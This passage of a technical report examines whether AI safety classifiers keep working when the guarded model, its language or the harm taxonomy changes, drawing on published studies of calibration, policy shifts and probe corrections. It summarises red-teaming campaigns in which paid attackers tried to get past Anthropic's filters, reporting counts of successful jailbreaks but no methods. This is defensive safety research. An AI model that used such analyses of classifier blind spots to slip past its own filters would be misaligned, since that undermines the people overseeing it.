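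Developers can also machine-translate the training data when they retrain a classifier. Kumar and colleagues translated WildGuard's training examples and kept the English labels. In a sample that people checked, the labels for the originals and the translations agreed almost perfectly (0.94 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement). They also added 430,000 real conversations labelled by a language model. The resulting classifier had an F1 of 0.741 on replies in their test set, compared with 0.657 for Llama Guard 3. Some of that lead probably came from training on data built in the same way as the test set.

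Training on translations alone gave an average F1 of 0.850 on the team's test, compared with 0.838 when the real conversations were included. But adding the conversations raised recall from 79.8% to 81.3% on a collection of outside datasets. A developer could therefore start with translated examples and add real ones later.

Retraining the classifier needs one large batch of translation and a fine-tuning run, while translating each exchange before scoring it adds work every time. Kumar and colleagues translated about 1.47 million training examples. A service that translated 100,000 non-English exchanges a day would reach that number in about 15 days. It would also have to wait for each translation before scoring, and that delay is a problem for a classifier that checks a reply while the model writes it. Translating first makes more sense for a language with little traffic, or as a stopgap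 until a retrained classifier is ready.

Developers may not need training data in every language. *CREST* (2025) groups 100 languages by similarity and trains on translations into 13 well-resourced ones, relying on the base model to apply what it learns to the rest. Small classifiers can also cover many languages. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports a macro-F1 of 0.861 on the PolyGuard test for a model with 0.8 billion parameters. Its developers measured performance in languages other than English at every major round of training, because they could not infer it from good English scores.

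Even checking the repair is difficult in the least-resourced languages. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* relied on two automated judges and on translating the text back, because nobody on the team could read Swahili or Amharic. A developer in that position should pay speakers of the language to label a sample of the successor's replies before trusting either repair.

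## Revised harm taxonomies

When a successor model writes in a new style or language, a developer can still label its replies by the old rules. Revising the harm taxonomy causes a concept shift, meaning that the correct label changes for some of the same text. Part of the old training data is then mislabeled. So is part of the old test data, and a classifier scores higher on those examples by keeping to the old definition.

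*ShieldGemma 2* (2025), which describes an image classifier from Google, reports that some pictures labelled as sexual, violent or illegal in an existing dataset did not violate Google's own policy. A classifier trained on the original labels would flag those pictures, which would be an error under Google's policy even though it is correct under the dataset's.

### What prompts a revision

When a successor model gains an ability, the taxonomy may need a new category. Meta's rule against identifying strangers in photographs, for example, had no use until the guarded model accepted images. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the company also often launches new models under stricter policies and adjusts them as it learns about the risks in use. The definition of harm may therefore change at launch and again later, without any further change to the model.

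A new law or company policy can change a harm taxonomy even when the guarded model stays the same. If a legislature bans a product, for example, advice on buying it might then count as harmful. *VLM as Policy* (2025) describes moderation at the video platform Kuaishou, where a language model proposed a new label whenever a forbidden video fitted none of the existing ones, and people reviewed the proposals. The list grew to more than 100 categories and kept growing after the system went live. If such a revision coincides with a model launch, a developer could easily blame the model for errors that the new rules caused.

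### Three revisions to eight labels

Suppose a developer has eight labelled replies and makes three revisions:

- "Privacy" becomes "Personal data", with the same definition.
- "Weapons and drugs" becomes two categories.
- "Medical advice" becomes wider. The old rule forbade only telling someone to stop a treatment. The new one also forbids recommending a dose of a prescription drug.

| Reply | Old label | New label | What happens to the old label |
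|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Gives a stranger's home address | Privacy | Personal data | A script can map it |
| 2. Explains how to build a gun | Weapons and drugs | Weapons | Someone must label it again |
| 3. Says where to buy cocaine | Weapons and drugs | Drugs | Someone must label it again |
| 4. Arranges to swap a gun for cocaine | Weapons and drugs | Weapons; Drugs | Someone must label it again |
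| 5. Tells a user to stop taking insulin | Medical advice | Medical advice | It survives |
| 6. Recommends a dose of a sleeping pill | Safe | Medical advice | Someone must label it again |
| 7. Explains how the same pill works | Safe | Safe | It survives, but only a check can show this |
| 8. Gives a bread recipe | Safe | Safe | It survives |

A script can't handle the split, because the old label doesn't record which half applies, and reply 4 needs both. (Merging two categories would be easy, since both old labels map to the same new one.)

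If the system uses only the verdict "safe" or "unsafe", the rename and the split change nothing, because replies 1 to 4 are still unsafe. Only reply 6 changes, from safe to unsafe. A classifier that was perfect under the old rules would miss every reply that the new rule was meant to catch, even though it would still be right about seven of the eight replies and have a recall of five out of six.

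The direction of a boundary change limits how many old labels need checking. Widening a rule can only make safe items unsafe, so the developer can skip everything already labelled unsafe. Narrowing a rule can only affect items in that category, so the developer can check those alone if the old labels record the category. Widening usually requires more checking because most traffic is safe.

*Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) notes that relabelling all the old data after a revision is often impractical. A search can reduce the work. The moderation system described in *Case as Judge* (2026) searches by keyword and by meaning for stored cases that a new policy might affect, and moderators check only those. In the example, a search for drug names and doses should find replies 6 and 7 and leave out the bread recipe, but it could miss a dose described in unusual words.

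Another approach is to store facts about each item and calculate the labels from them. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used three vision-language models to record 53 facts about each of 8,973 images, such as whether it showed a real weapon or a medical setting, and took the majority answer. Written rules then turned the facts into labels. After a revision, the developer changes the rule and recalculates the labels without looking at the images again. This would have relabelled reply 6 automatically, but only if the stored facts included whether a reply recommends a dose.

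### Three designs

A classifier with fixed categories learns the rules only from labelled examples, not from the policy text, so a change of policy requires retraining, as OpenAI points out. However, developers can rename a category by relabelling its output, or drop one by ignoring its output, without retraining. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) also lets them choose the active categories and the threshold with every request. None of these options would teach the classifier the rule about doses.

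A policy-reading classifier receives the rules along with each item. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which comes in two downloadable sizes, reasons about how a written policy applies to the item and then gives a verdict. To add the rule about doses, the developer adds a sentence to the policy. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate, and that the reasoning takes a lot of compute. In some of its launches, safety reasoning of this kind took as much as 16% of the total compute.

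*GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) presents a much smaller classifier, with 0.3 billion parameters. Its input is a schema listing the tasks and possible labels, followed by the text to check. The model computes a vector for each label based on the text and the other labels, and a small network turns each vector into a score. Because it scores all the labels at once instead of writing out an answer, it took 26 milliseconds on short inputs, compared with 426 for Qwen3Guard 8B. Its average F1 on replies was 0.827, against 0.841 for Qwen3Guard.

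A developer could in principle add "recommends a dose" to GLiGuard's schema, but there is little reason to trust the score for a label the model wasn't trained on. GLiGuard was trained on 14 harm categories, and its paper describes choosing among the tasks and labels it supports. The paper leaves tests of other schemas to future work.

Renaming a category is riskier for a classifier that takes label names as input. In *Jev-Guard*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) built a classifier for agents' actions that scores each label by comparing the input with the words in the label's name. They warn that rewording a label can change the predictions. A new name therefore has to be tested with this kind of classifier, although renaming needs no work when the categories are fixed.

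In the remaining design, the developer generates the training data from a written constitution. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a model trained only to be helpful writes requests for each category in the constitution, then harmful and harmless replies to them. Another model removes accidental refusals, and further steps vary the examples. After a revision, the developer can edit the constitution and replace the affected category's examples with newly generated ones, without searching the old data for wrong labels.

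The new data should include harmless items close to the new boundary, such as reply 7. *HaloGuard 1.0* also started from a constitution, and of its roughly 1.26 million records, 48% are such items and 35% are harmful. Any mistake the generating model makes about the new rule will end up in the labels and, after retraining, in the classifier.

### Whether a new policy text is enough

Editing a policy takes much less work than retraining, so it would be the obvious choice if classifiers reliably followed the new text. Song and colleagues tested whether they do, using images. Their benchmark has 28 policies, each with rules on one of seven subjects for a particular setting. A policy for medical education, for instance, may allow nudity that a family policy forbids. Each of the 2,000 test items combines one of 265 images with seven policies, one for each subject, and is unsafe if the image violates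 any of them. All but three of the images are safe in some items and unsafe in others.

F1 can be fairly high even if a classifier ignores the policy, so the team also calculated a policy shift score. It uses pairs of items that have the same image but opposite correct answers, and counts a pair only if the classifier gets both right. A classifier that always gives an image the same verdict gets one item in every pair right and scores 0.

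The table separates policies from the family that Song and colleagues used to train their own classifier from policies they held out.

| Model | F1, familiar policies | Shift score, familiar | F1, held-out policies | Shift score, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.292 | 2% | 0.099 | 1% |
| GuardReasoner-VL 7B | 0.615 | 11% | 0.542 | 10% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.578 | 43% | 0.578 | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.670 | 45% | 0.742 | 56% |
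| PolicyShiftGuard 7B | 0.868 | 74% | 0.670 | 70% |

The two existing safety classifiers hardly responded to the policy. GuardReasoner-VL had a higher F1 than GPT-5.4 on the familiar policies but a shift score only a quarter as high. It was probably recognising risky pictures whether or not the policy allowed them.

Song and colleagues built PolicyShiftGuard by fine-tuning a general vision-language model, first on ordinary examples and then on pairs with the same image, where one policy forbids it and the other permits it. The training adds a penalty for each pair:

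penalty = max(0, m − [s(forbids) − s(permits)])

Here s is the model's score for "unsafe" under each policy, and m is the margin by which the two scores should differ. Removing this penalty while keeping the same training examples lowered the model's average F1 from 0.769 to 0.592. *SingGuard* uses a related method, relabelling the same item under edited policies. Some of its edits leave the correct verdict unchanged, which should stop the classifier from learning that every edit reverses the answer.

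The held-out test resembles the situation of a developer who has just written a new rule, since the classifier hasn't been trained on the policies it must apply. On that test, PolicyShiftGuard still got the most pairs right, but its F1 was 20 points lower than on familiar policies. Gemini 3 Flash was more accurate overall (78% against PolicyShiftGuard's 70%), and human reviewers were right 90% of the time. Training on pairs evidently makes a classifier more responsive to the policy, but it doesn't guarantee that the classifier will apply an unfamiliar one correctly.

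Training on a single policy can make a model worse at following others. Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, had people label 62 pairs of images under five policies, ranging from one that allows everything to one that forbids even a kiss. A general model fine-tuned on the most permissive policy learned to classify every image as safe, so its F1 was 0 under the other four. Fine-tuning on the strictest policy raised F1 under that policy from 0.70 to 0.84 but lowered accuracy under the most permissive one from 47% to 41%.

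Text classifiers have a similar problem. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) tested DynaGuard, a classifier built to follow custom policies, on items it should flag, after deleting only the rules that each item violated. The right answer was then "safe", but DynaGuard gave it in only 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a general model half its size, did so in 64%, and in 82% when it reasoned first. A developer who deletes a rule may therefore find that the classifier still enforces it. Changing only the order of the rules also cut DynaGuard's accuracy, from 82% to 74%.

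Whether a rule edit works can also depend on which of a classifier's outputs the system uses. Hu and colleagues edited rules on subjects such as data retention and tested Jev-Guard on 30 actions whose correct answer changed and 30 whose answer didn't. Its choice between "compliant" and "violation" was right both before and after the edit for 21 of the changed actions, and right for all the unchanged ones. Its separate safe-or-unsafe output was right for all the changed actions but only 24 of the unchanged ones. It kept flagging six actions that stored data for 14 days, which the rules allowed.

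Longer policies are harder to apply, mainly because their rules interact. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) provides three policies for each of 1,000 conversations. The first has about 16 independent rules. The second adds exceptions and conditions, such as a rule that applies only if the user mentions a deadline. The third expresses similar rules through invented concepts that could not have been in any model's training data. The table shows how often each model identified exactly the rules that the conversation violated.

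| Model | Independent rules | With exceptions and conditions | With invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54% | 35% | 13% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 39% | 2% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B, one rule at a time | 47% | 42% | 8% |

These figures overstate the difficulty for an ordinary filter. A typical conversation violated about six rules, and a model that named five of them would fail this test but still block the exchange. Also, few real revisions use invented concepts. The fall from 39% to 2% should still concern anyone who plans to add exceptions to a long policy. Checking one rule at a time recovered most of the loss, but someone had to group each rule with its exceptions beforehand, and a policy of this kind needs about 29 checks per conversation.

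In a similar test, OpenAI gave the models several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if every label was right. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger model got 46.3% of items right and the smaller one 43.6%.

Some classifiers score much better on held-out taxonomies but could still miss the items that a revision was about. *PolicyMem* (2026) describes a classifier whose average AUROC fell only from 0.958 to 0.930 when its developers held out each of five taxonomies in turn. They also removed the held-out taxonomy's entries from the classifier's memory, so it can't have been following the new rules. The result suggests that different taxonomies agree about most items, as the old and new rules do for seven of the eight replies above.

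Adding policies to the training data seems to help mostly with similar policies. In *UniGuard* (2026), adding policies from one policy benchmark's training set raised the score on that benchmark from 64.8 to 70.3, but scores on two other benchmarks barely changed.

For the rule about doses, a developer with a policy-reading classifier should edit the policy text first and test it on pairs like replies 6 and 7. The edit should change the verdict on reply 6 but not on reply 7. An average score over all traffic would hide a failure on either reply.

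### Correcting a fixed classifier's verdicts

A developer whose classifier can't take a policy as input has an option short of retraining. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, leave the classifier's weights alone and add probes that predict when its verdict conflicts with the developer's policy. These probes read the classifier's own activations, not the guarded model's. The method works as follows:

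1. The developer labels a set of exchanges under the new policy and runs the old classifier on them.
2. One probe learns to recognise wrong "safe" verdicts, and another learns to recognise wrong "unsafe" verdicts.
3. In use, the probe that matches the classifier's verdict estimates the probability that the verdict is right. If this is below 0.5, the system reverses the verdict.

The probes can work because a classifier's activations may contain information that its verdict doesn't use, as Jiao and Anderson found with tool calls. In the example, the activations might distinguish a recommended dose from a general explanation even though the old classifier passed both.

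Sandoval and Topcu tried the method on three classifiers and two datasets, with GPT-5 Nano applying the written policy to supply the labels. These are the results on PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of prompts and replies:

| Classifier | Verdicts that agree with the policy, before and after | Missed harmful items now caught | False-positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 86.4%, 92.6% | 70% | 4.9%, 8.0% |
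| WildGuard | 90.6%, 93.2% | 38% | 12.0%, 6.7% |
| Beaver | 78.7%, 92.0% | 81% | 1.8%, 8.8% |

Agreement also rose on the other dataset, by 1 to 4 points. Part of the gain on PKU-SafeRLHF came with more false alarms, especially for Beaver, which had flagged too little under this policy. The probes also learned how GPT-5 Nano applied the policy, including its mistakes. Agreement between the verdicts and human labels improved in four of the six combinations.

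One part of the experiment resembles a real revision. The policy had a rule that made agreeing to help with a harmful request a violation, even if the reply contained nothing harmful. Llama Guard 3 and Beaver had not learned this rule, and on PKU-SafeRLHF their recall was about 12 points lower for these violations than for the kinds they had been trained on. The probes brought the two within 1.8 points of each other, but a gap remained on the other dataset. WildGuard, whose training covered the rule, gained nothing from the probes.

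The method avoids fine-tuning, but the probes still need examples labelled under the new policy. It can also fail when the classifier's activations don't contain the necessary distinction. In a separate test with Llama Guard 3, Sandoval and Topcu kept the policy fixed and added traffic from harm categories that they had left out of the probes' training. Refitting the probes with up to four batches of 300 new labels brought performance back close to the earlier standard in 79 of 100 runs. In 13 runs, performance fell short even with all the available labels. For one of those 13, the researchers fine-tuned the classifier on 480 labelled items, and it met the standard with refitted probes.

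A developer also needs access to the classifier's activations. Probes given only the classifier's final score caught far fewer of the harmful items it had missed, because it had often passed those items with high confidence. This repair is therefore much weaker for a classifier available only through an online service.

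## Whether a text classifier carries over to a successor's outputs

A successor model can differ slightly from its predecessor in style, reply length and refusal habits all at once. Even after ruling out obvious problems, such as new media or a new harm taxonomy, a developer still needs to know whether the old text classifier works on the new model's outputs. No published study seems to have measured this directly for successive versions of a model. The closest evidence suggests that a classifier's accuracy depends on which model wrote the reply, but it gives no reliable estimate of how much accuracy is lost after a typical update.

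### The missing experiment

The ideal experiment would run the old classifier, at its old threshold, on replies from the original model and its successor to the same prompts, and compare its recall and false-positive rate on the two sets. People would label all the replies without knowing which model wrote them. Meta's model cards for Llama Guard don't report this test.

The same people need to label the old model's replies and the successor's. When Mishra and colleagues had two people label the same 1,050 replies, the first marked 161 as harmful and the second marked 103. If the first had labelled the old model's replies and the second the successor's, the number marked harmful would have fallen by more than a third even if the two models had written identical text.

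Two models given the same prompts may produce harmful replies on different subjects. In that study, only 3.5% of the prompts that drew a harmful reply from any of the seven models drew one from all seven. A successor may therefore give harmful replies on subjects where the old model refused, and this alone could change the classifier's recall. Researchers could check by recalculating recall on only the prompts that both models answered harmfully. If recall falls there too, the likelier cause is the way the new model writes. Consecutive versions may share more failures than the seven models did, since 43 prompts drew harmful replies from all three Gemma models and none of the other four.

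The amount of labeling required is probably one reason nobody has published this experiment. With a model as safe as Qwen 2.5 14B was in that study, people would have to label about 6,700 replies to find 100 harmful ones. Tests of probes that read prompts don't require new labels, because a prompt keeps its label when the model changes. Shire and Kim could therefore reuse their labels to show that a frozen probe flagged 2.2 times as many harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts after Phi-3.5-mini replaced Phi-3-mini.

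### Why precision and F1 can mislead

The experiment compares recall and the false-positive rate because precision and F1 also depend on how common harmful replies are, as the earlier example with Qwen and Gemma showed. The number of harmful replies missed also depends on how common they are. Suppose a classifier has 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate on every model's replies. The table shows its results on 10,000 replies at the harm rates of Gemma 3 27B (6.19%) and Qwen 2.5 14B (1.5%).

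| | 6.19% harmful | 1.5% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | 619 | 150 |
| Caught | 495 | 120 |
| Missed | 124 | 30 |
| False alarms | 94 | 99 |
| Precision | 84% | 55% |
| F1 | 0.82 | 0.65 |

If a developer replaced the more harmful model with the less harmful one, precision would fall by 29 points, even though the number of harmful replies reaching users would fall from 124 to 30. A developer who watched only precision might retrain the classifier unnecessarily. To bring precision back to 84%, the developer would have to cut the false-positive rate to about 0.23% without losing any recall.

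The opposite mistake, thinking the classifier has improved when it has become worse, is more dangerous. Suppose harmful replies rise from 1.5% to 6.19% of all replies and the classifier's recall drops from 80% to 50%. Precision would then rise from 55% to 77%, even though the classifier would miss half of a much larger number of harmful replies.

### Replies before and after an update

One published comparison comes close to the ideal experiment, though a model supplied the labels. *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a method for making reasoning models safer and uses Llama Guard to judge a model's replies before and after the training. As a check, a second judge, based on a DeepSeek model, relabelled the trained model's replies to 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. Llama Guard flagged 62 replies, the DeepSeek judge flagged 49, and both flagged 36.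 If the DeepSeek labels were correct, Llama Guard's recall on the trained model was 73% (36 of 49) and its false-positive rate was 7.4% (26 of 351).

The paper gives less detail about the original model, but enough to set a lower limit on the false-positive rate. In 252 pairs of replies, Llama Guard called the original reply unsafe and the new one safe. The DeepSeek judge called the new reply safe in 246 of these pairs, and in 146 of those it also agreed that the original was unsafe. It therefore considered at least 100 of the flagged original replies harmless. If the pairs come from the same 400 requests, as they seem to, Llama Guard's false-positive rate on the original model was at least 40%.

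By this standard, the rate fell from at least 40% to 7.4% without any change in the classifier. The harmless replies probably became easier to judge, because a model with more safety training tends to refuse plainly, while the original model may have written more borderline replies. The DeepSeek judge also seems to have required more evidence to label an original reply unsafe, according to a manual inspection mentioned in the paper. Part of the 40% is therefore a disagreement about what counts as harm. This disagreement would matter again if a successor gave partial help where its predecessor had plainly refused.

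In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) collected replies from consecutive versions of two models, but their purpose was to study systems that look up documents and add them to the user's prompt. They gave up to 6,795 harmful requests, each with five Wikipedia passages, to eight models, including Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, and versions 0.2 and 0.3 of Mistral 7B. Five classifiers then judged the 54,179 replies twice, with and without the passages in the classifier's input.

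Adding the passages reversed 8.4% of the verdicts on average. Each classifier's rate varied widely depending on which model wrote the reply, and no model's replies caused the most reversals in every classifier. Replies from Gemma 7B caused the fewest reversals in Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 4 but the most in gpt-oss-20b. So a developer can't assume that a successor that works well with one classifier will work well with another.

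A reversal may replace a wrong verdict with the correct one. She and her colleagues labelled 150 of the reversals by hand and found that 64% had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. They didn't label the rest of the replies, so they couldn't calculate recall or the false-positive rate for each model. With those labels, their collection would provide most of what the ideal experiment needs: the same requests, unchanged classifiers and consecutive versions.

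### Replies from different models

In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) tested Llama Guard 3 and three other classifiers on 6,642 human-labelled replies. The replies came from Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 32B, which are different models rather than successive versions of one. The prompts were 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, either unaltered or with one of four kinds of jailbreak.

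The HarmBench classifier correctly classified 45% of the replies from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from Gemma 3 27B when the requests were unaltered. Half of the replies in this test were harmful, so guessing would have scored 50%. The test averaged about 137 replies for each combination of model and attack, so the 13-point gap is about twice its standard error, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

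These scores are a poor guide to performance on ordinary traffic, because people labelled only replies that another classifier, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. They judged only 1,437 of the 6,642 replies harmful, or 22%. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies.) StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged all the harmless replies, and other classifiers often make the same mistakes.

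A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose StrongREJECT wrongly flags 90 of 900 harmless replies. A second classifier catches 80% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 81 of the 900, but 54 of its false alarms are among the 90 that fooled StrongREJECT. On a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies drawn from the full set, it would be right 85.5% of the time:

(80% + 91%) ÷ 2 = 85.5%

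If the test used only replies that StrongREJECT had flagged, the classifier would correctly pass 36 of the 90 harmless ones, or 40%. With the same recall, its accuracy would be 60%. A useful classifier could therefore score near 50% in the study.

The labellers' definition of harm may also have lowered the scores. They counted a reply as harmful if it tried to comply with the request, even if its instructions would not have worked. Llama Guard 3 uses its own list of hazards, so some of its apparent errors may come from this difference.

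On these hard cases, at least, resetting the threshold would have helped little. JailJudge, one of the four classifiers, had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.64 on replies from Llama 3.1 8B, depending on the attack, so it was little better than chance at ranking harmful replies above harmless ones. All four classifiers performed slightly better on larger models' replies on average, but the order of difficulty among the attacks changed from one model to another. A test on plain requests alone could therefore miss a problem that appears only when users attack the successor.

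Schwinn and colleagues also found requests on which the classifiers nearly all agreed and were mostly wrong. This suggests that if a developer saves money by having a panel of models label the successor's replies, people should check a sample of the unanimous verdicts as well as the disputed ones.

### Whether a score means the same thing

A developer who keeps an old threshold assumes that a given score means about the same on the successor's replies as on the old model's. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested this for nine classifiers and ten models. A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, of 100 verdicts given with 90% confidence, about 90 should be right. The researchers sorted the verdicts into 15 bins by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error:

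ECE = Σ (nₘ ÷ N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of verdicts in bin m, N is the total number of verdicts, and the other two terms are averages within the bin. An ECE of 0 means perfect calibration, and the paper treats anything above 10% as poor.

The replies came from a HarmBench validation set that includes many jailbreaks. The table gives F1 followed by ECE for five of the classifiers on four of the models.

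| Classifier | Llama 2 | Qwen | Koala | Zephyr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.444, 10.5% | 0.667, 23.0% | 0.746, 27.4% | 0.727, 38.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.600, 27.4% | 0.824, 17.1% | 0.775, 36.5% | 0.877, 23.1% |
| Aegis Guard, defensive | 0.312, 40.8% | 0.667, 27.1% | 0.699, 31.3% | 0.893, 30.9% |
| MD-Judge | 0.556, 24.1% | 0.791, 14.4% | 0.753, 26.2% | 0.926, 17.9% |
| WildGuard | 0.800, 17.0% | 0.913, 9.2% | 0.816, 37.3% | 0.945, 21.3% |

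Both measures vary widely between models, but some of the variation in F1 probably comes from how often each model wrote harmful replies. Eight of the nine classifiers had their lowest F1 on Llama 2, a model that refuses readily. A classifier with 80% recall and a 10% false-positive rate would have an F1 of 0.84 if half the replies were harmful and 0.59 if a tenth were.

Llama Guard's results fit this explanation. Its F1 was lowest on Llama 2, even though Meta had trained it on replies from Llama models. Its calibration, however, was best there. If most of Llama 2's replies were plain refusals, Llama Guard could be confident and correct on nearly all of them, which would lower its expected calibration error. Its F1 would still depend on how it handled the few harmful replies.

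The samples are also small. Each model has between 33 and 69 replies, an average of two to five for each of the 15 bins. In a bin of three, accuracy can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so a classifier that is 90% confident will be off by at least 10 points even if its confidence is exactly right. WildGuard's ECE was 13.1% on the whole set but averaged 19.8% across the ten models. Some of that increase is probably noise, but the rest may be real, because overconfidence on one model and underconfidence on another can cancel out when researchers pool the replies.

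Liu and colleagues suggest that classifiers carry over better if their training data include replies from several models. The Aegis classifiers were trained only on Mistral's replies, while WildGuard was trained on a more varied set, and WildGuard's F1 varied much less. The HarmBench classifiers also did well after varied training, but the test came from their own project, which gave them an advantage. The classifiers differ in too many other ways for these results to prove that varied training data helps. Even so, a developer who has to retrain anyway could include replies from several models with little extra effort.

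Temperature scaling, which divides a classifier's raw scores by a constant to make it more or less confident, didn't remove the problem. Liu and colleagues chose the constant on a different dataset. Across the ten models, average ECE fell from 27.8% to 25.8% for Llama Guard 3 and from 19.8% to 18.2% for WildGuard, and it rose slightly for MD-Judge. A constant chosen on the successor's own replies might do better, but the developer would need labels for those replies.

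### Models absent from the training data

When a successor model arrives, the classifier's training data usually contain none of its replies, which makes classifying them a harder test than classifying replies from models in the training data. Mishra and colleagues collected 41,944 replies from seven models, fine-tuned their classifiers on replies from all seven, and tested them on the same models' replies to new prompts. The F1 scores after fine-tuning therefore measure performance only on models represented in the training data.

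Because the data are public, other researchers could train a classifier on the outputs of six of the models, test it on those of the seventh, and repeat for each model. Comparing the results with those of a classifier trained on all seven would show how much worse a classifier does on an unfamiliar model. Training on Gemma 2 and testing on Gemma 3 would be closest to a real succession, although the Gemma models in the collection all differ in size.

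Such a test would need more harmful replies than the current test set contains. Each model answered 1,000 test prompts. At the overall harm rates, that gives about 62 harmful replies from Gemma 3 27B and 15 from Qwen 2.5 14B. One missed reply would change recall on Qwen by almost 7 percentage points. Researchers could get about 90 harmful replies from Qwen by using all 6,000 prompts and holding out a different group each time.

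*The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) reports two tests of whether a classifier carries over to other models, using the related task of detecting machine-written text. Detectors trained without text from the target model had an average AUROC of 0.929 across six models, and adding that text to the training data brought no improvement. A detector trained only on text from GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, averaged 0.949 on modern models, within 0.002 of detectors trained on each modern model separately.

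A text classifier can carry over across several generations when the signal it uses stays the same. These detectors rely on statistical patterns in how models choose words, which newer models still produce. A safety classifier relies partly on what a reply says and partly on how models refuse or comply, and developers deliberately change how models refuse. The detectors' results are therefore encouraging only for a safety classifier that has learned to judge content. The results are also AUROC scores, which don't show whether an old threshold would still give the same false-positive rate.

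In *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026), Jeon, Medler and colleagues at the consulting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers came closer to testing a safety classifier on new models. They fine-tuned two small classifiers on replies from 16 models, fixed the thresholds on validation data, then ran the classifiers on 42,899 replies from four frontier models. Two of the four, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were among the 16 training models, but GPT-5.4 and GPT-OSS 120B were not. The larger classifier had a recall of 85% and a precision of 30%, while the smaller one had a recall of 58% and a precision of 52%.

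Those figures can't show how well the classifiers carried over, because Jeon and colleagues don't separate the two unfamiliar models from the two familiar ones. The prompts also came from benchmarks absent from the training data, so the new prompts could explain any drop.

Another problem is that Jeon and colleagues used the benchmarks' labels, which describe the prompts, so a harmful request keeps its label even if the model refuses it. Their recall figures therefore don't measure the share of harmful replies that a classifier caught. The published precision and recall also imply that only about 4.8% of the items counted as harmful, which is hard to reconcile with benchmarks built largely from harmful requests. Labeling the replies themselves and reporting results separately for each model would make the test much more useful.

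### Three Claude models and four filters

Anthropic's published tests cover three guarded models, but they varied the filter as well as the model. Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack four systems. They counted an attack method as a serious vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Filter | Guarded model | Serious vulnerabilities | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per thousand attempts |
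|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.01871 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.00885 |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.00878 |
| Probe, then the probe with a text classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.00505 |

Cunningham and colleagues gave little weight to the change from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 because they thought robustness depends mainly on the classifier. This is plausible for determined attackers, who may already be able to get past the model's refusals and have only the classifier left to defeat.

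The table can't confirm it, because no two rows have the same filter and different guarded models. The filter and the model both changed between Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, and again between Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5. Only the two Opus 4 systems share a guarded model, so comparing them shows the effect of changing the filter.

The counts are too small to detect anything but a large effect. At the rate for Sonnet 3.7, 226,000 attempts would produce about 4.2 serious vulnerabilities on average, and two or fewer would occur by chance about one time in five. The single vulnerability in the Sonnet 4.5 system is even less informative, because one or none would occur nearly half the time at the previous system's rate. The questions and the payments to attackers also changed during the series of tests.

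Even with larger counts, the vulnerability rate would not be a substitute for recall, because it depends on two things:

successful attempts = attempts the model answers in detail × share of those the classifier misses

Suppose a model gives detailed answers to 100 harmful requests and the classifier misses 2% of those answers, so two get through. If the successor answers only 50 and the classifier misses 4%, two still get through. The system would be as safe as before, but the classifier would be missing twice the share of harmful replies. A developer who kept that classifier would be relying on the successor's refusals, and more harmful replies could get through if a later version refused less.

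The tests also provide little evidence about false alarms on a new model. The first two systems had thresholds set for the same refusal rate on WildChat, but the older pair refused 0.073% of production traffic and the exchange classifier refused 0.038%. Because filters with equal refusal rates on one set of conversations can differ almost twofold on another, a refusal rate from a public collection is a poor guide to the rate on a successor's traffic.

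The last two systems both include a text classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues don't report whether the classifier's weights were the same in both systems, or its recall on each guarded model's replies. Anthropic could approximate the missing experiment by running one version of the classifier, at one threshold, on hand-labelled replies from Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 to the same prompts.

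## Testing the old classifier and choosing the repair

A developer can run a small version of the missing experiment, with one classifier and one successor. It won't settle how well classifiers carry over in general, but it is enough for deciding whether to keep this one. The steps are:

1. List what the successor can read, write and do that the old model couldn't.
2. Collect its outputs on stored prompts, and on new prompts that use the new abilities.
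3. Have people label a sample of the outputs.
4. Run the old classifier on the sample at its deployed threshold, and calculate recall and the false-positive rate.
5. Run the classifier silently on live traffic, recording its verdicts without blocking anything.
6. Keep the classifier, repair it or replace it.

### Collecting the outputs

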